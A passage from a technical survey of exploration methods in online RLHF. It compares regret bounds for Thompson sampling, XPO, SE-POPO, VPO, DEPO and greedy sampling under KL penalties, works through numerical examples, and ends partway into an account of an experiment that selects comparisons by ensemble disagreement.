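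The eluder dimension measures how many times new data can surprise a learner. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but clearly differ on that one. In the example with eight writing styles, one of which earns 1, it is 7. After six or fewer failures, two candidates can still disagree about the next style, but after seven the learner knows that the eighth is the winner. The number of possible surprises is different from the amount to learn, which is only 3 bits here. With 1,000 styles, there are 999 possible surprises but only 10 bits to learn. If rewards are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d, because d well-chosen inputs determine all the weights. Wu and Sun apply the definition to differences in reward between two trajectories, since comparisons provide information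 only about those differences.

In the earlier problem with 10 unrelated responses, 1,000 possible reward functions and a reward range of 1, the last term of the eluder bound is about 13,000 over 10,000 rounds, while two policies can lose at most 20,000. The information-based bound gave 2,990 for one policy. The number of responses enters the information-based bound as a square root but enters the eluder bound directly.

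With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, 1/κ equals 2 + e^H + e^(−H), so the bound grows exponentially with the trajectory length H.

Computing an exact posterior is rarely possible, so Wu and Sun also give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear problems that adds random noise to its estimates of rewards and future values and then plans as usual. Its regret bound holds for every environment. The main term grows like d³H^(5/2)√T and depends on the slope only through 1/√κ, but the bound also has a constant term of order d^(17/2) H^(11/2) / κ^(3/2), which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 10 features and 4 steps. Two policies together can lose at most 8 units per round, so the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss for the first 30 trillion rounds.

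Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draw an estimate of each action's long-run value instead of separate transitions and rewards. Their complexity measure is the Bellman eluder dimension, which counts surprises about whether an action's estimated value matches its reward plus the value of the next state. Their regret bound also grows like √T and has the factor 1/κ, which they give as 2 for the sigmoid. This is too low, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so 1/κ is at least 4. Over trajectories of four steps it is 57, as in Wu and Sun, which makes the bound 28 times larger than a factor of 2 would.

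Feng and Fu also require the set of candidates to include every average of candidates that a posterior could produce. After T comparisons, there are up to 2^T possible records of people's choices, each with its own posterior. The logarithm of the number of candidates can therefore grow in proportion to T, and in that case the bound becomes √(T × T) = T, which guarantees nothing. Feng and Fu acknowledge this problem for finite sets of candidates. Linear functions avoid it because an average of linear functions is linear.

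### Optimism as one extra term in DPO

Most optimistic algorithms search over every environment consistent with the data, which nobody can do for a language model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduces XPO, an algorithm that gets a similar effect by adding one term to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO relies on an identity. Let π_ref be the starting model, b the weight of the KL penalty, and V⋆ the highest value that any policy can reach after the penalty. For every response y to a given prompt, the best policy π⋆ satisfies

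b × log[π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)] = r(y) − V⋆.

A language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each response, up to a constant. DPO adjusts the probabilities until these rewards fit people's choices.

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current model and one from the starting model, and a person compares them. Training then minimises the DPO loss plus a small weight times the log-probability of all the responses drawn from the starting model so far. The extra term makes the new model less likely to produce those responses.

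Rearranging the identity shows why this is a form of optimism. Since V⋆ = r(y) − b × log[π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)], a low probability for an ordinary response implies a high value for the best policy. Suppose b is 0.1 and an ordinary response has a reward of 1. If the model writes this response half as often as the starting model did, the implied value is 1.07. If it writes the response a hundredth as often, the implied value is 1.46. The extra term moves training toward higher implied values, and the DPO loss counteracts it wherever past comparisons contradict those values.

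Without such a term, a model may never produce the response it needs to learn about. Xie and colleagues prove this in a two-response problem for online DPO, which draws both responses in each comparison from the current model. With b = 0.01 and an unfavourable starting model, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best value. This is consistent with the logarithmic regret bounds for greedy sampling in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), because both bounds grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

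XPO's own guarantee concerns the best policy it finds in T rounds. Its shortfall, after the KL penalty, is at most of order

(V_max + R_max) × e^(2R_max) × √(C log|Π| / T).

|Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max, which limits how far their implied rewards can spread, is usually about R_max. C is the coverability, which measures how well a single distribution of responses can cover everything the candidates might write. Suppose there are five candidate models. A mixture that picks one at random writes any given response at least a fifth as often as the candidate most likely to write it, so C is at most 5, however many responses are possible. A guarantee based on the starting model's own coverage could be far worse, because the starting model may almost never write what another candidate writes often.

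The exponential factor makes this result much weaker when the reward range is large. For choosing among the five models with a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives about 176,000 comparisons when R_max is 1 and 39 trillion when R_max is 5. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees had it too.

### What a large gap does to a label

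At a reward gap z, the sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is also the variance of a single choice. A learner that compares the same two responses n times can therefore estimate their gap with a standard error of about 1/√(n × slope).

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

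At a reward gap of 10, the better response wins nearly all of the 2.2 million comparisons, and the estimate depends on the roughly 100 that the worse response wins.

Large reward gaps can occur in practice. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with one correct answer, where people should almost always prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, near-certain preferences require a large reward gap.

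Regret bounds imply even more labels than the table shows, because most proofs, including the repaired one for IDS, assume the smallest possible slope in every comparison. The number of labels in the table grows like e^gap, but a regret bound with the factor 1/κ implies growth like e^(2R_max), and XPO's bound implies growth like e^(4R_max).

Part of this cost is avoidable, because the gaps stay small if the opponent improves along with the learner.

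### Moving the opponent up in stages

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, uses this observation. It runs a simpler procedure, POPO, about R_max times. In each run, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed opponent. The first opponent is the starting model, and each later opponent is the policy that the previous run produced.

POPO is designed to maximize its win rate against its current opponent. It adds a bonus for predicted win rate to the DPO objective, whereas XPO's bonus is for predicted reward. POPO's regret is also measured in win rates, so the proof doesn't have to divide by a slope. If preferences are linear in d features and the KL weight is small enough, this regret is at most of order √(dT log|R|), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

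A policy with a high win rate against a bad opponent is better than that opponent, even if it isn't good. Suppose the best policy is 10 units better than the starting model and beats it almost every time. A run that gets within 25 percentage points of the best policy's win rate produces a policy that wins at least about 75% of comparisons against the starting model. For a single pair of responses, this means a lead of about 1.1 units. Ten such steps close the 10-unit gap, and each needs only a rough estimate of the win rate.

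Once the opponent is good, win rates translate into rewards at a reasonable price. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 unit better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The factor is linear in R_max where earlier proofs had an exponential. SE-POPO then finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of comparisons of order

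d × R_max⁷ × log|R| / ε².

The seventh power is large, so how much it improves on an exponential depends on which exponential it replaces. The next table shows how the required number of comparisons grows with the reward range, leaving out everything else in the bounds.

| R_max | SE-POPO: R_max⁷ | Thompson sampling of Wu and Sun: 1/κ² | XPO: e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 | 55 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 23,000 | 490 million |
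| 10 | 10 million | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

SE-POPO's factor is always smaller than XPO's, but it is smaller than the Thompson sampling factor only when the reward range is below about 2 or above about 7.

The theorem also requires that the KL weight shrink faster than 1/√T and that the best policy not be too far from the starting model in KL divergence. The second condition is mild. Even if the starting model writes the best response only once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

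The linearity assumption is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues assume that the chance of winning is linear in d features of the two responses, but they also assume Bradley–Terry, which makes it a curved function of rewards. Both can hold if every pair of responses has its own feature, but then d is as large as the number of pairs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an earlier bound for linear problems that doesn't depend on the slope because it assumes a linear preference model. So Chen and colleagues' bound may avoid an exponential because of this assumption as well as the changing opponent. When there are few responses, the improvement is real, because d is small even with a feature for each pair. An appendix to the SE-POPO paper replaces linearity with a more general complexity measure, but that measure could be exponentially large when the rewards, rather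 than the win rates, are linear in the features.

### Optimism that compares the wrong responses

Li and Yan construct problems where optimistic algorithms lose a constant amount per round for exponentially many rounds, which shows that at least some of the exponential factors in earlier bounds are not artefacts of the proofs.

The first problem concerns VPO, another algorithm that adds an optimistic bonus to RLHF. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy. It favours reward functions under which the best policy beats the calibration policy by the widest margin. It then draws both responses from its updated model.

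Suppose there are three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The starting model writes each a third of the time, and the calibration policy usually gives the good one. With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between bad responses, so VPO has no data on the good one. VPO chooses reward estimates that make the lead over the calibration policy as large as possible, so it sets the good response's reward to 0 and at least one bad response's reward to the maximum. The new model then almost never writes the good response, so the next comparison is again between bad ones and doesn't correct the error.

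VPO can keep comparing bad responses only with each other, which doesn't reduce its uncertainty about how they compare with the good one. If the maximum reward is 1 and the KL weight is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds, with a loss of at least 0.5 in each round after the first. The expected regret over that period is therefore at least about 900. The number of rounds grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by the KL weight, whatever the bonus size.

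An obvious fix is to draw one response from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret XPO and a similar algorithm, SELM, as doing this with the starting model as the calibration policy. The problem is then that the opponent is weak, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10. That lower bound is much less damaging, at an expected regret of only 1.6 over 10,000 rounds.

Li and Yan's remedy changes the calibration policy in every round. The learner looks for a policy that might beat its current one by a wide margin, then compares a response from each. The comparison therefore addresses the same uncertainty that made the new policy attractive. The algorithms of Wu and Sun and of Feng and Fu also compare the two latest policies, but they explore by random draws.

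Without a KL penalty, the regret of Li and Yan's algorithm is at most of order (A^(3/2) R_max^(3/2) + A² R_max) × √T for A responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 responses and a reward range of 10, this bound is 2,000√T, which falls below the largest possible loss after 40,000 rounds. The bound with the factor 1/κ would need hundreds of millions of rounds to do the same.

With a KL penalty of weight b, regret grows like T^((b+1)/(b+2)), provided that the starting model doesn't strongly favour responses that people clearly reject. For b = 0.02, close to the value used for InstructGPT, the exponent is 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 of a square root. For b = 1 it is 0.667. Li and Yan conjecture that this growth rate is unavoidable if the exponential is removed. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, so the factor A² makes it useless for complete texts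 unless the learner can apply what it learns about one response to similar ones.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes DEPO, an algorithm that keeps a record of which kinds of response people have already compared. The bonuses in XPO and POPO don't directly include this information.

DEPO averages a language model's internal activations over each response to get a list of 512 numbers, and describes a pair of responses by the difference between their lists. A matrix summarises the pairs that people have compared so far. From this matrix, DEPO calculates a new pair's uncertainty, which measures how unfamiliar the pair is. With standard settings, the uncertainty falls to a tenth of its starting value if 99 past pairs differed in exactly the same way as the new one, and doesn't fall at all if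 none did. DEPO adds the uncertainty to the predicted reward gap when it calculates its bonus, so unfamiliar pairs get a larger bonus.

The accompanying theorem measures regret in win rates and assumes that rewards are linear in d features. In the general case, regret from exploration is of order e^(O(S)) × d√T, where S bounds the reward gaps. Like POPO, DEPO measures regret in win rates, but its regret still depends exponentially on the reward range, so changing the definition of regret does not remove the exponential on its own.

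The theorem gives a second bound for problems where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space. If γ measures the coverage of the least covered direction, the main exploration term becomes e^(O(S)) × √(dT/γ). Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound can't improve on the general one, although the paper presents it as an improvement. The theorem assumes that a pair's feature vector has length at most 1, so the coverage over all d directions adds up to at most 1, and the least covered direction gets at most 1/d. With γ = 1/d, the new bound is d√T, the same as the general one, and any smaller γ makes it larger. For d = 512 and a γ ten times smaller than the maximum, it is about 1,600√T instead of 512√T.

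DEPO's bonus may still be useful, because avoiding familiar comparisons is sensible regardless of the worst-case bound. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a faster rate than that of the older methods.

### Converting choices back into rewards

All these algorithms were designed for comparisons, but Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can often do the exploring instead.

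Their procedure first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory as a reference. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the procedure asks people only if the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. People then compare the new trajectory with the reference many times, and the procedure converts the win rate into a reward difference. For example, a win rate of 73% means that the new trajectory's reward is 1 unit higher.

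The guarantee has four conditions:

- The learner knows the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities.
- The curve's slope is at least κ over all differences that can occur.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The reinforcement-learning algorithm still works when its rewards contain small errors.

Under these conditions, the algorithm needs exactly as many interactions with the environment as it would with ordinary rewards. It also needs on the order of D_R² / (κ² g²) labels, where D_R is the eluder dimension of the rewards and g is the error the algorithm can tolerate.

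Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences requires little or no extra data, which is true of interactions but not of labels. For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 4 steps, where people compare single steps and the goal is a policy within 0.1 of the best, their bounds give 320,000 trajectories and about 100 million labels, leaving out constants and logarithms. If people compare whole trajectories, 1/κ² alone rises from 26 to 3,200, and it keeps growing like e^(2H) as trajectories get longer. A random trajectory is also about the weakest baseline one could choose, so comparisons with good policies will soon fall on the flat part of the curve. The repeated comparisons must also be independent, so asking one rater the same question a hundred times wouldn't work.

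The reduction shows that a learner can use comparisons without a new exploration method. It is much less informative about how to use few of them, which matters to developers who pay for labels.

Wang and colleagues have another reduction for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is then to find a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. If preferences depend only on the final state, two copies of an algorithm designed for changing rewards can find this policy by playing against each other. In the same small problem, the bound is about 3 million comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the slope because the goal is a win rate. A language model meets the condition on preferences because its final state contains the whole response, but this also makes the number of states astronomical.

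### Reading the bounds side by side

The table shows how each guarantee depends on the number of rounds and on the reward range. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the bound limits | Growth | Complexity measure | Effect of slope or range | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sun, Thompson sampling | Bayesian regret of both policies | √T | Eluder dimension | 1/κ | Exact posterior |
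| Wu and Sun, added noise | Worst-case regret of both policies | √T, plus a huge constant | Number of features | 1/√κ in the main term | Linear rewards and transitions |
| Feng and Fu | Bayesian regret of both policies | √T | Bellman eluder dimension | 1/κ | Candidates include all posterior averages |
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Shortfall of best policy found, after KL penalty | 1/√T | Coverability | e^(2R_max) | Deterministic transitions |
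| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | Shortfall of final policy | 1/√T | Features of a pair | R_max^(7/2) | Win rates linear in features |
| Li and Yan | Regret after KL penalty | T^((b+1)/(b+2)) | Number of responses | Polynomial | One prompt |
| DEPO | Regret in win rates | √T | Number of features | e^(O(S)) | Linear rewards |
| Wang and colleagues, reward reduction | Labels for a policy within ε of the best | Usually 1/ε² | Eluder dimension | 1/κ² | Known curve, robust algorithm |

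The rows don't form a ranking because their bounds measure different things. Regret of order √T, averaged over T rounds, matches a shortfall of order 1/√T, but Bayesian regret, worst-case regret and the shortfall of a final policy are different guarantees. For Wu and Sun, T counts rounds, many of which may need no label, while every round of XPO uses one. SE-POPO's d describes win rates and DEPO's d describes rewards, so the two can differ greatly on the same problem.

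Regret in win rates is the easiest to misread. Suppose the opponent's reward is 10 units below the best policy's, and the learner keeps using a policy whose reward is 5 units below the best. The best policy beats the opponent in 99.995% of comparisons, and the learner's policy does so in 99.3%. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret is about 66 in win rates and 50,000 in reward.

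## Is deliberate exploration needed if the model stays close to its starting point?

IDS, Thompson sampling and optimism all change what a learner shows people so that it learns faster. Greedy sampling makes no such change. The learner fits a reward model to the comparisons so far, trains the language model on it, and collects the next comparisons from whatever the new model writes. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can get stuck on a familiar style. In RLHF, however, the KL penalty keeps the model's outputs random, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that this randomness can be enough exploration.

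### The policy that the penalty produces

With a KL penalty of weight b, training aims to maximise

J(π) = expected reward of π − b × D(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model. For each prompt, exactly one policy does this:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. The best policy is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of reward, and a smaller b makes the reweighting steeper. The table shows three kinds of answer to one prompt.

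| Answer | Starting model | Reward | Best policy, b = 1 | Best policy, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0.2 | 86.2% | 2.8% |
| With an example | 9% | 0.5 | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| With a diagram | 1% | 1.0 | 2.1% | 91.7% |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor e^(r/b) lies between 1 and e^(1/b), and so does Z. Every response therefore keeps at least e^(−1/b) times its starting probability. The greedy policy uses estimated rewards in the same formula, so the same minimum applies to its responses, however wrong the estimates are.

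How much this helps depends on b. Suppose the learner wrongly thinks that a diagram earns 0. With b = 1, the greedy policy still draws about one diagram per 126 answers, and people's choices will soon correct the mistake. With b = 0.1, it draws one per 2,000 answers, and with b = 0.02, close to InstructGPT's value, it draws one per 650 billion.

The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a second safeguard. It takes one response in each comparison from the greedy policy and the other from the starting model, so a diagram appears in at least 1% of comparisons regardless of the learner's current estimates.

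### Why regret can grow like log T

The paper proves that this algorithm's regret, measured after the KL penalty, grows only as log T. The proof has three steps, with η = 1/b.

1. The regret in one round is at most η times the average squared error of the estimated rewards.
2. After t comparisons, the squared error is of order 1/t for the kinds of response the learner has been showing. No greedy policy differs from another by more than a factor of e^(2η) on any response, so the estimate carries over to other policies at that price.
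3. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T.

The square in step 1 comes from the penalty. Take two responses with the same true reward and the same starting probability, and let b = 1. If the learner overrates one of them by 0.1, it writes that one 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers its reward minus the penalty by 0.00125. Doubling the error to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss, to 0.005. Without a penalty, an error of 0.1 can make the learner always choose a response that is nearly 0.1 worse, so the loss is proportional to the error. Since the error shrinks like 1/√t, the loss shrinks like 1/√t without the penalty and like 1/t with it. Over 10,000 rounds, the terms 1/√t add up to 198, and the terms 1/t add up to 9.8.

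The constants are much less attractive. For the Bradley–Terry model, the proof gives

regret(T) ≤ 4η e^(2η+1) × d × log(N T/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. (The theorem in the main text has e^η, but the proof needs e^(2η).)

| Penalty b | η | Factor 4η e^(2η+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
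| 0.04 | 25 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

A penalty of 0.04 is already strong by some practical standards. In the mathematical-reasoning experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), it delayed the collapse of training but greatly reduced accuracy, because it kept the model too close to its starting point. With d = 5, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the regret bound becomes informative within 10,000 rounds if b = 1, but needs about 10 trillion rounds if b = 0.1.

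The paper also covers preferences that no reward function describes, where the exponential grows as fast as e^(9η). In the offline case, it shows that the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows like 1/ε, where older results had 1/ε². For b = 1 and comparisons between the starting model's own responses, a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 120,000 comparisons. A shortfall of 0.001 takes ten times as many, compared with a hundred times as many under the older rate.

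The experiments used six possible responses, linear rewards and η = 1, with five runs per method. Greedy sampling's regret grew about as fast as that of optimistic methods and ended slightly higher. This is an easy test, because with only six responses and a strong penalty, the learner gets all the data it needs by chance.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the eluder dimension from the bound, leaving η e^(2η) × log T × log(N T/δ) when the learner sees numerical rewards. This is a large reduction in the example with 1,000 writing styles, where the eluder dimension is 999. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism, and its bound keeps the eluder dimension but has no exponential. Ignoring logarithms, greedy sampling has the better bound if e^(2η) is below the eluder dimension, which with 1,000 styles requires b to be above about 0.29.

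### A different yardstick

Logarithmic regret doesn't contradict the standard proof that bandit regret must grow like √T in the worst case, because the two results compare the learner with different policies. In the √T result, regret is measured against the policy with the highest reward, while in the KL-regularised results it is measured against π⋆, which gives up some reward to stay close to the starting model.

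In the example with three answers, a learner that uses π⋆ from the first round has no regularised regret. But with b = 1, its average reward is 0.25, whereas always drawing a diagram would give a reward of 1. Its ordinary regret is about 7,500 after 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T. Lowering b to 0.05 reduces the ordinary regret over those 10,000 rounds to about 2, but the factor in the greedy bound becomes 5 × 10¹⁹.

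Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out where one growth rate gives way to the other. Their learner chooses among K unrelated actions and sees a noisy reward each time. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee regularised regret below

- ηK log T if η is at most √(T/K), and
- √(KT) if η is larger.

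An optimistic algorithm nearly achieves both. With a weak penalty, regret therefore grows as √T at first and becomes logarithmic only after about η²K rounds. For b = 0.02 and 1,000 actions, that is 2.5 million rounds.

These results depend linearly on η. An optimistic learner can therefore avoid the exponential dependence in this setting, so the e^(2η) factor in the greedy bounds comes either from the lack of exploration or from a loose proof. The case of a rare but excellent response shows that the lack of exploration causes at least part of it.

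Suppose the starting model writes such a response once in a million tries. That response has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and b is 0.02. The best policy writes it almost every time, and its value after the penalty is 1 − 0.02 × 13.8 = 0.72. A greedy learner that assigns a reward of 0 to unseen responses keeps sampling from the starting model. With two responses per comparison, it needs about 500,000 comparisons on average to find the good one, and its regret by then is about 360,000.

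With b = 1, even the best policy writes the excellent response less than three times in a million, so a learner that doesn't know the response is excellent and keeps sampling from the starting model loses only about 0.0000007 per round. A strong penalty makes exploration unnecessary partly because even the best policy would rarely use what exploration finds.

### Judging only the top answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, redefines regret in another way. He sets aside the random policy and defines regret as the difference in true reward between the best response and the one that the learned reward model ranks first. Kang proves that, under this definition, the total regret of greedy RLHF stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. Offline, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

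The theorem has three main conditions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- Finitely many reward functions approximate all the candidates to any chosen accuracy.
- Under every candidate, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin.

Given the margin, the learner makes a mistake only if its reward estimates are wrong by a substantial amount. The probability of this after t comparisons falls like e^(−ct) for some constant c. These probabilities form a geometric series, so their sum is finite even over infinitely many rounds.

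The margin condition is very restrictive. Suppose one candidate ranks answer A first and another ranks B first. If we gradually change the first candidate into the second, the top answers tie at some point, which violates the condition. The parameters of a neural network can change gradually in this way, so if the candidates are all the settings of such a network within fixed limits, they can meet the condition only if they already agree on the best answer, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore informative only when the candidates are separate alternatives, such as a finite list. A fixed margin is also implausible for real text, since deleting a comma from the best answer barely changes its reward.

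The constant can also be very large. If b = 1, centred rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and a wrong reward function predicts choices worse than the true one by 0.01 nats per comparison, the formula allows the largest possible loss in more than 300 million rounds. The constant grows like e^(8ηB), where B is the largest centred reward, so a weaker penalty makes it much larger.

Kang's simulation did far better on the same kind of six-response problem, with η between 1 and 3. The regret of the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. But Kang chose a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.27, and by 1.9 on average, a lead at which people prefer the best response 87% of the time. Kang also points out that the candidate reward functions included one that gives every response 0, which violates the margin condition.

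Still, his distinction is useful. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward needs the top of the ranking to be right, and the reward model may achieve that long before the policy's probabilities settle. But the measure doesn't count the poor answers that people read during training.

### Preferences that go in circles

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves the faster rate for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty is one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level.

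Their model of preferences gives each response a list of d features, φ, and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂).

The matrix Θ records how strongly each feature beats every other, and swapping two features reverses the sign. This allows preferences to form a cycle. Suppose a concise answer beats a thorough one, a thorough one beats a funny one, and a funny one beats a concise one, each with a score of 1. People then prefer the winner of each pair 73% of the time.

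The goal is again a von Neumann winner, but with penalties on both sides. Regret measures how far the learner's policy falls short of an even contest with its strongest opponent. Leaving out constants, Lee and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling is the smaller of

(η/κ) × (d⁴/C_min) × (log T)² and d² × √(T/(κ C_min)) × log T,

where κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The second expression doesn't contain η, so it still holds without any penalty, where the familiar √T returns. Neither expression is exponential in η.

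C_min replaces the exponential. Lee and colleagues assume the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. C_min, which is at most 1/d, measures how well that policy covers the least covered direction. Each comparison pairs a response from the greedy policy with one from the exploration policy, so the learner still explores through the second response. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers already do something similar when they sample from several models or at several temperatures (settings that control how random the output is).

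Even with 10 features, the best possible coverage and η = 1, the (log T)² expression becomes the smaller of the two only after more than 100 million rounds.

A penalty also reduces regret for a learner that explores for a fixed phase and then stops, which is at best of order T^(2/3) without the penalty. With the penalty, exploring for T₀ rounds leaves a squared error of order 1/T₀, so the later rounds add about T/T₀ regret in total. Setting T₀ to √T makes the regret from exploring and the regret from the later rounds both grow like √T.

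### Responses the starting model hardly ever writes

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a coverage coefficient to measure how readily the starting model produces good responses. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response above its probability under the starting model. In the three-answer example with b = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability of a diagram from 1% to 91.7%, so the coefficient is about 92. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance.

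Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can need at least as many labels as the smaller of this coefficient and e^(R_max/b). XPO's bonus avoids that limit on labels, but Foster and colleagues show that exploration can't avoid a similar limit on computation. Any algorithm that accesses the language model by drawing responses from it may need at least that many draws, however it chooses which responses to show people.

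The two limits are very different for a developer because a draw costs far less than a human judgement. If a good response appears once in 10,000 draws, a passive learner needs thousands of comparisons to see it once. An active learner can generate 10,000 responses and request comparisons for only a few unusual ones. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, similarly uses extra draws from the starting model, and the number of labels it needs doesn't grow with the coverage coefficient. If the good response appears once in 10¹² draws, neither learner will find it, and IDS won't either, because it can only choose among responses the model generates.

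Exploring token by token can help with long answers. If the starting model gives each right token a probability of one half, it produces the right next token in two tries on average, but a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Foster and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the running time of token-by-token exploration depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers.

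Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that each round of online DPO makes good responses more common, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative, and that existing methods benefit from this without an exploration bonus. An offline learner that keeps sampling from the starting model does not get this benefit. This improvement in coverage is probably the best argument for greedy sampling in practice, but it requires a starting model that already writes good responses occasionally.

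*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model almost never produces the rewarded answer. The unmodified Qwen3-8B model produced a target string 0.00% of the time, while a fine-tuned version produced it 42.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact string succeeded with the fine-tuned version and failed completely with the unmodified one. In a reasoning task, a model that had been shown the correct derivation reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. The rewards in these experiments were automatic, but human raters can't prefer an answer that never appears either.

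The greedy proofs also assume that training reaches the exact policy in the formula, which guarantees every response a minimum probability, but real training may not reach it. The penalty D(π‖π_ref) is small if the trained model mostly writes responses the starting model would write, even if it has stopped writing many of the starting model's other responses. The divergence in the opposite direction, D(π_ref‖π), would be large in that case. *ARMOR* (2026) found that strengthening the penalty shrank the first divergence sharply but left the second disproportionately large, and that the trained models had dropped whole lines of reasoning.

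*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect this when the penalty is weak and the network can't represent the ideal policy. Suppose the network can represent a varied policy that earns 0.99 and another that earns 1 by always giving the same answer, but has 4.6 nats more KL divergence. With b = 0.01, the extra penalty is 0.046, which outweighs the 0.01 gain in reward, so training favours the varied policy. With b = 0.001, the extra penalty is only 0.0046, so training favours the single-answer policy. Two draws from that policy are identical, so the learner gets no information from comparing them.

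## What have experiments on language models found?

Two experiments from 2026 got different results from choosing comparisons carefully. At Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 preference choices to reach a win rate that took offline RLHF 200,000. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that careful selection had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. The two teams used different selection rules and baselines, so both results can be right. Neither team tested the algorithm of Qi and colleagues.

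### A tenfold saving in choices

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning but before any RLHF. They collected one choice between two responses for each of 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, science and other subjects. The choices were simulated using a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team scored both responses with this model, then drew the choice at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's, over 1,000 new prompts.

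The team compared four methods.

| Method | Responses compared | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest model | After every 25,600 choices, starting again from scratch |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current model | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The two of 16 with the highest choice variance | After every 64 choices |

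Asghari and colleagues estimated choice variance with an ensemble. A reward model normally has one head, the final part that outputs the score. They added 100 more, which increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each extra head combines a fixed random network with a second network that learns from the choices. The random networks make the heads' scores differ at first. Training brings the scores together on the kinds of response that the simulator has already compared, but the scores still differ on unfamiliar kinds.

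Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the rater will choose the first response, and the learner shows the pair whose predictions vary most.

### Disagreement is different from a 50–50 prediction

A learner with a single reward model can look for pairs of answers where the model predicts a 50% chance that a person would prefer either one. An ensemble of reward models can help distinguish pairs where people's preferences are evenly split from pairs where the learner has too little data to predict the preference.

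| Predictions of the heads | Average | Variance | Information from one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
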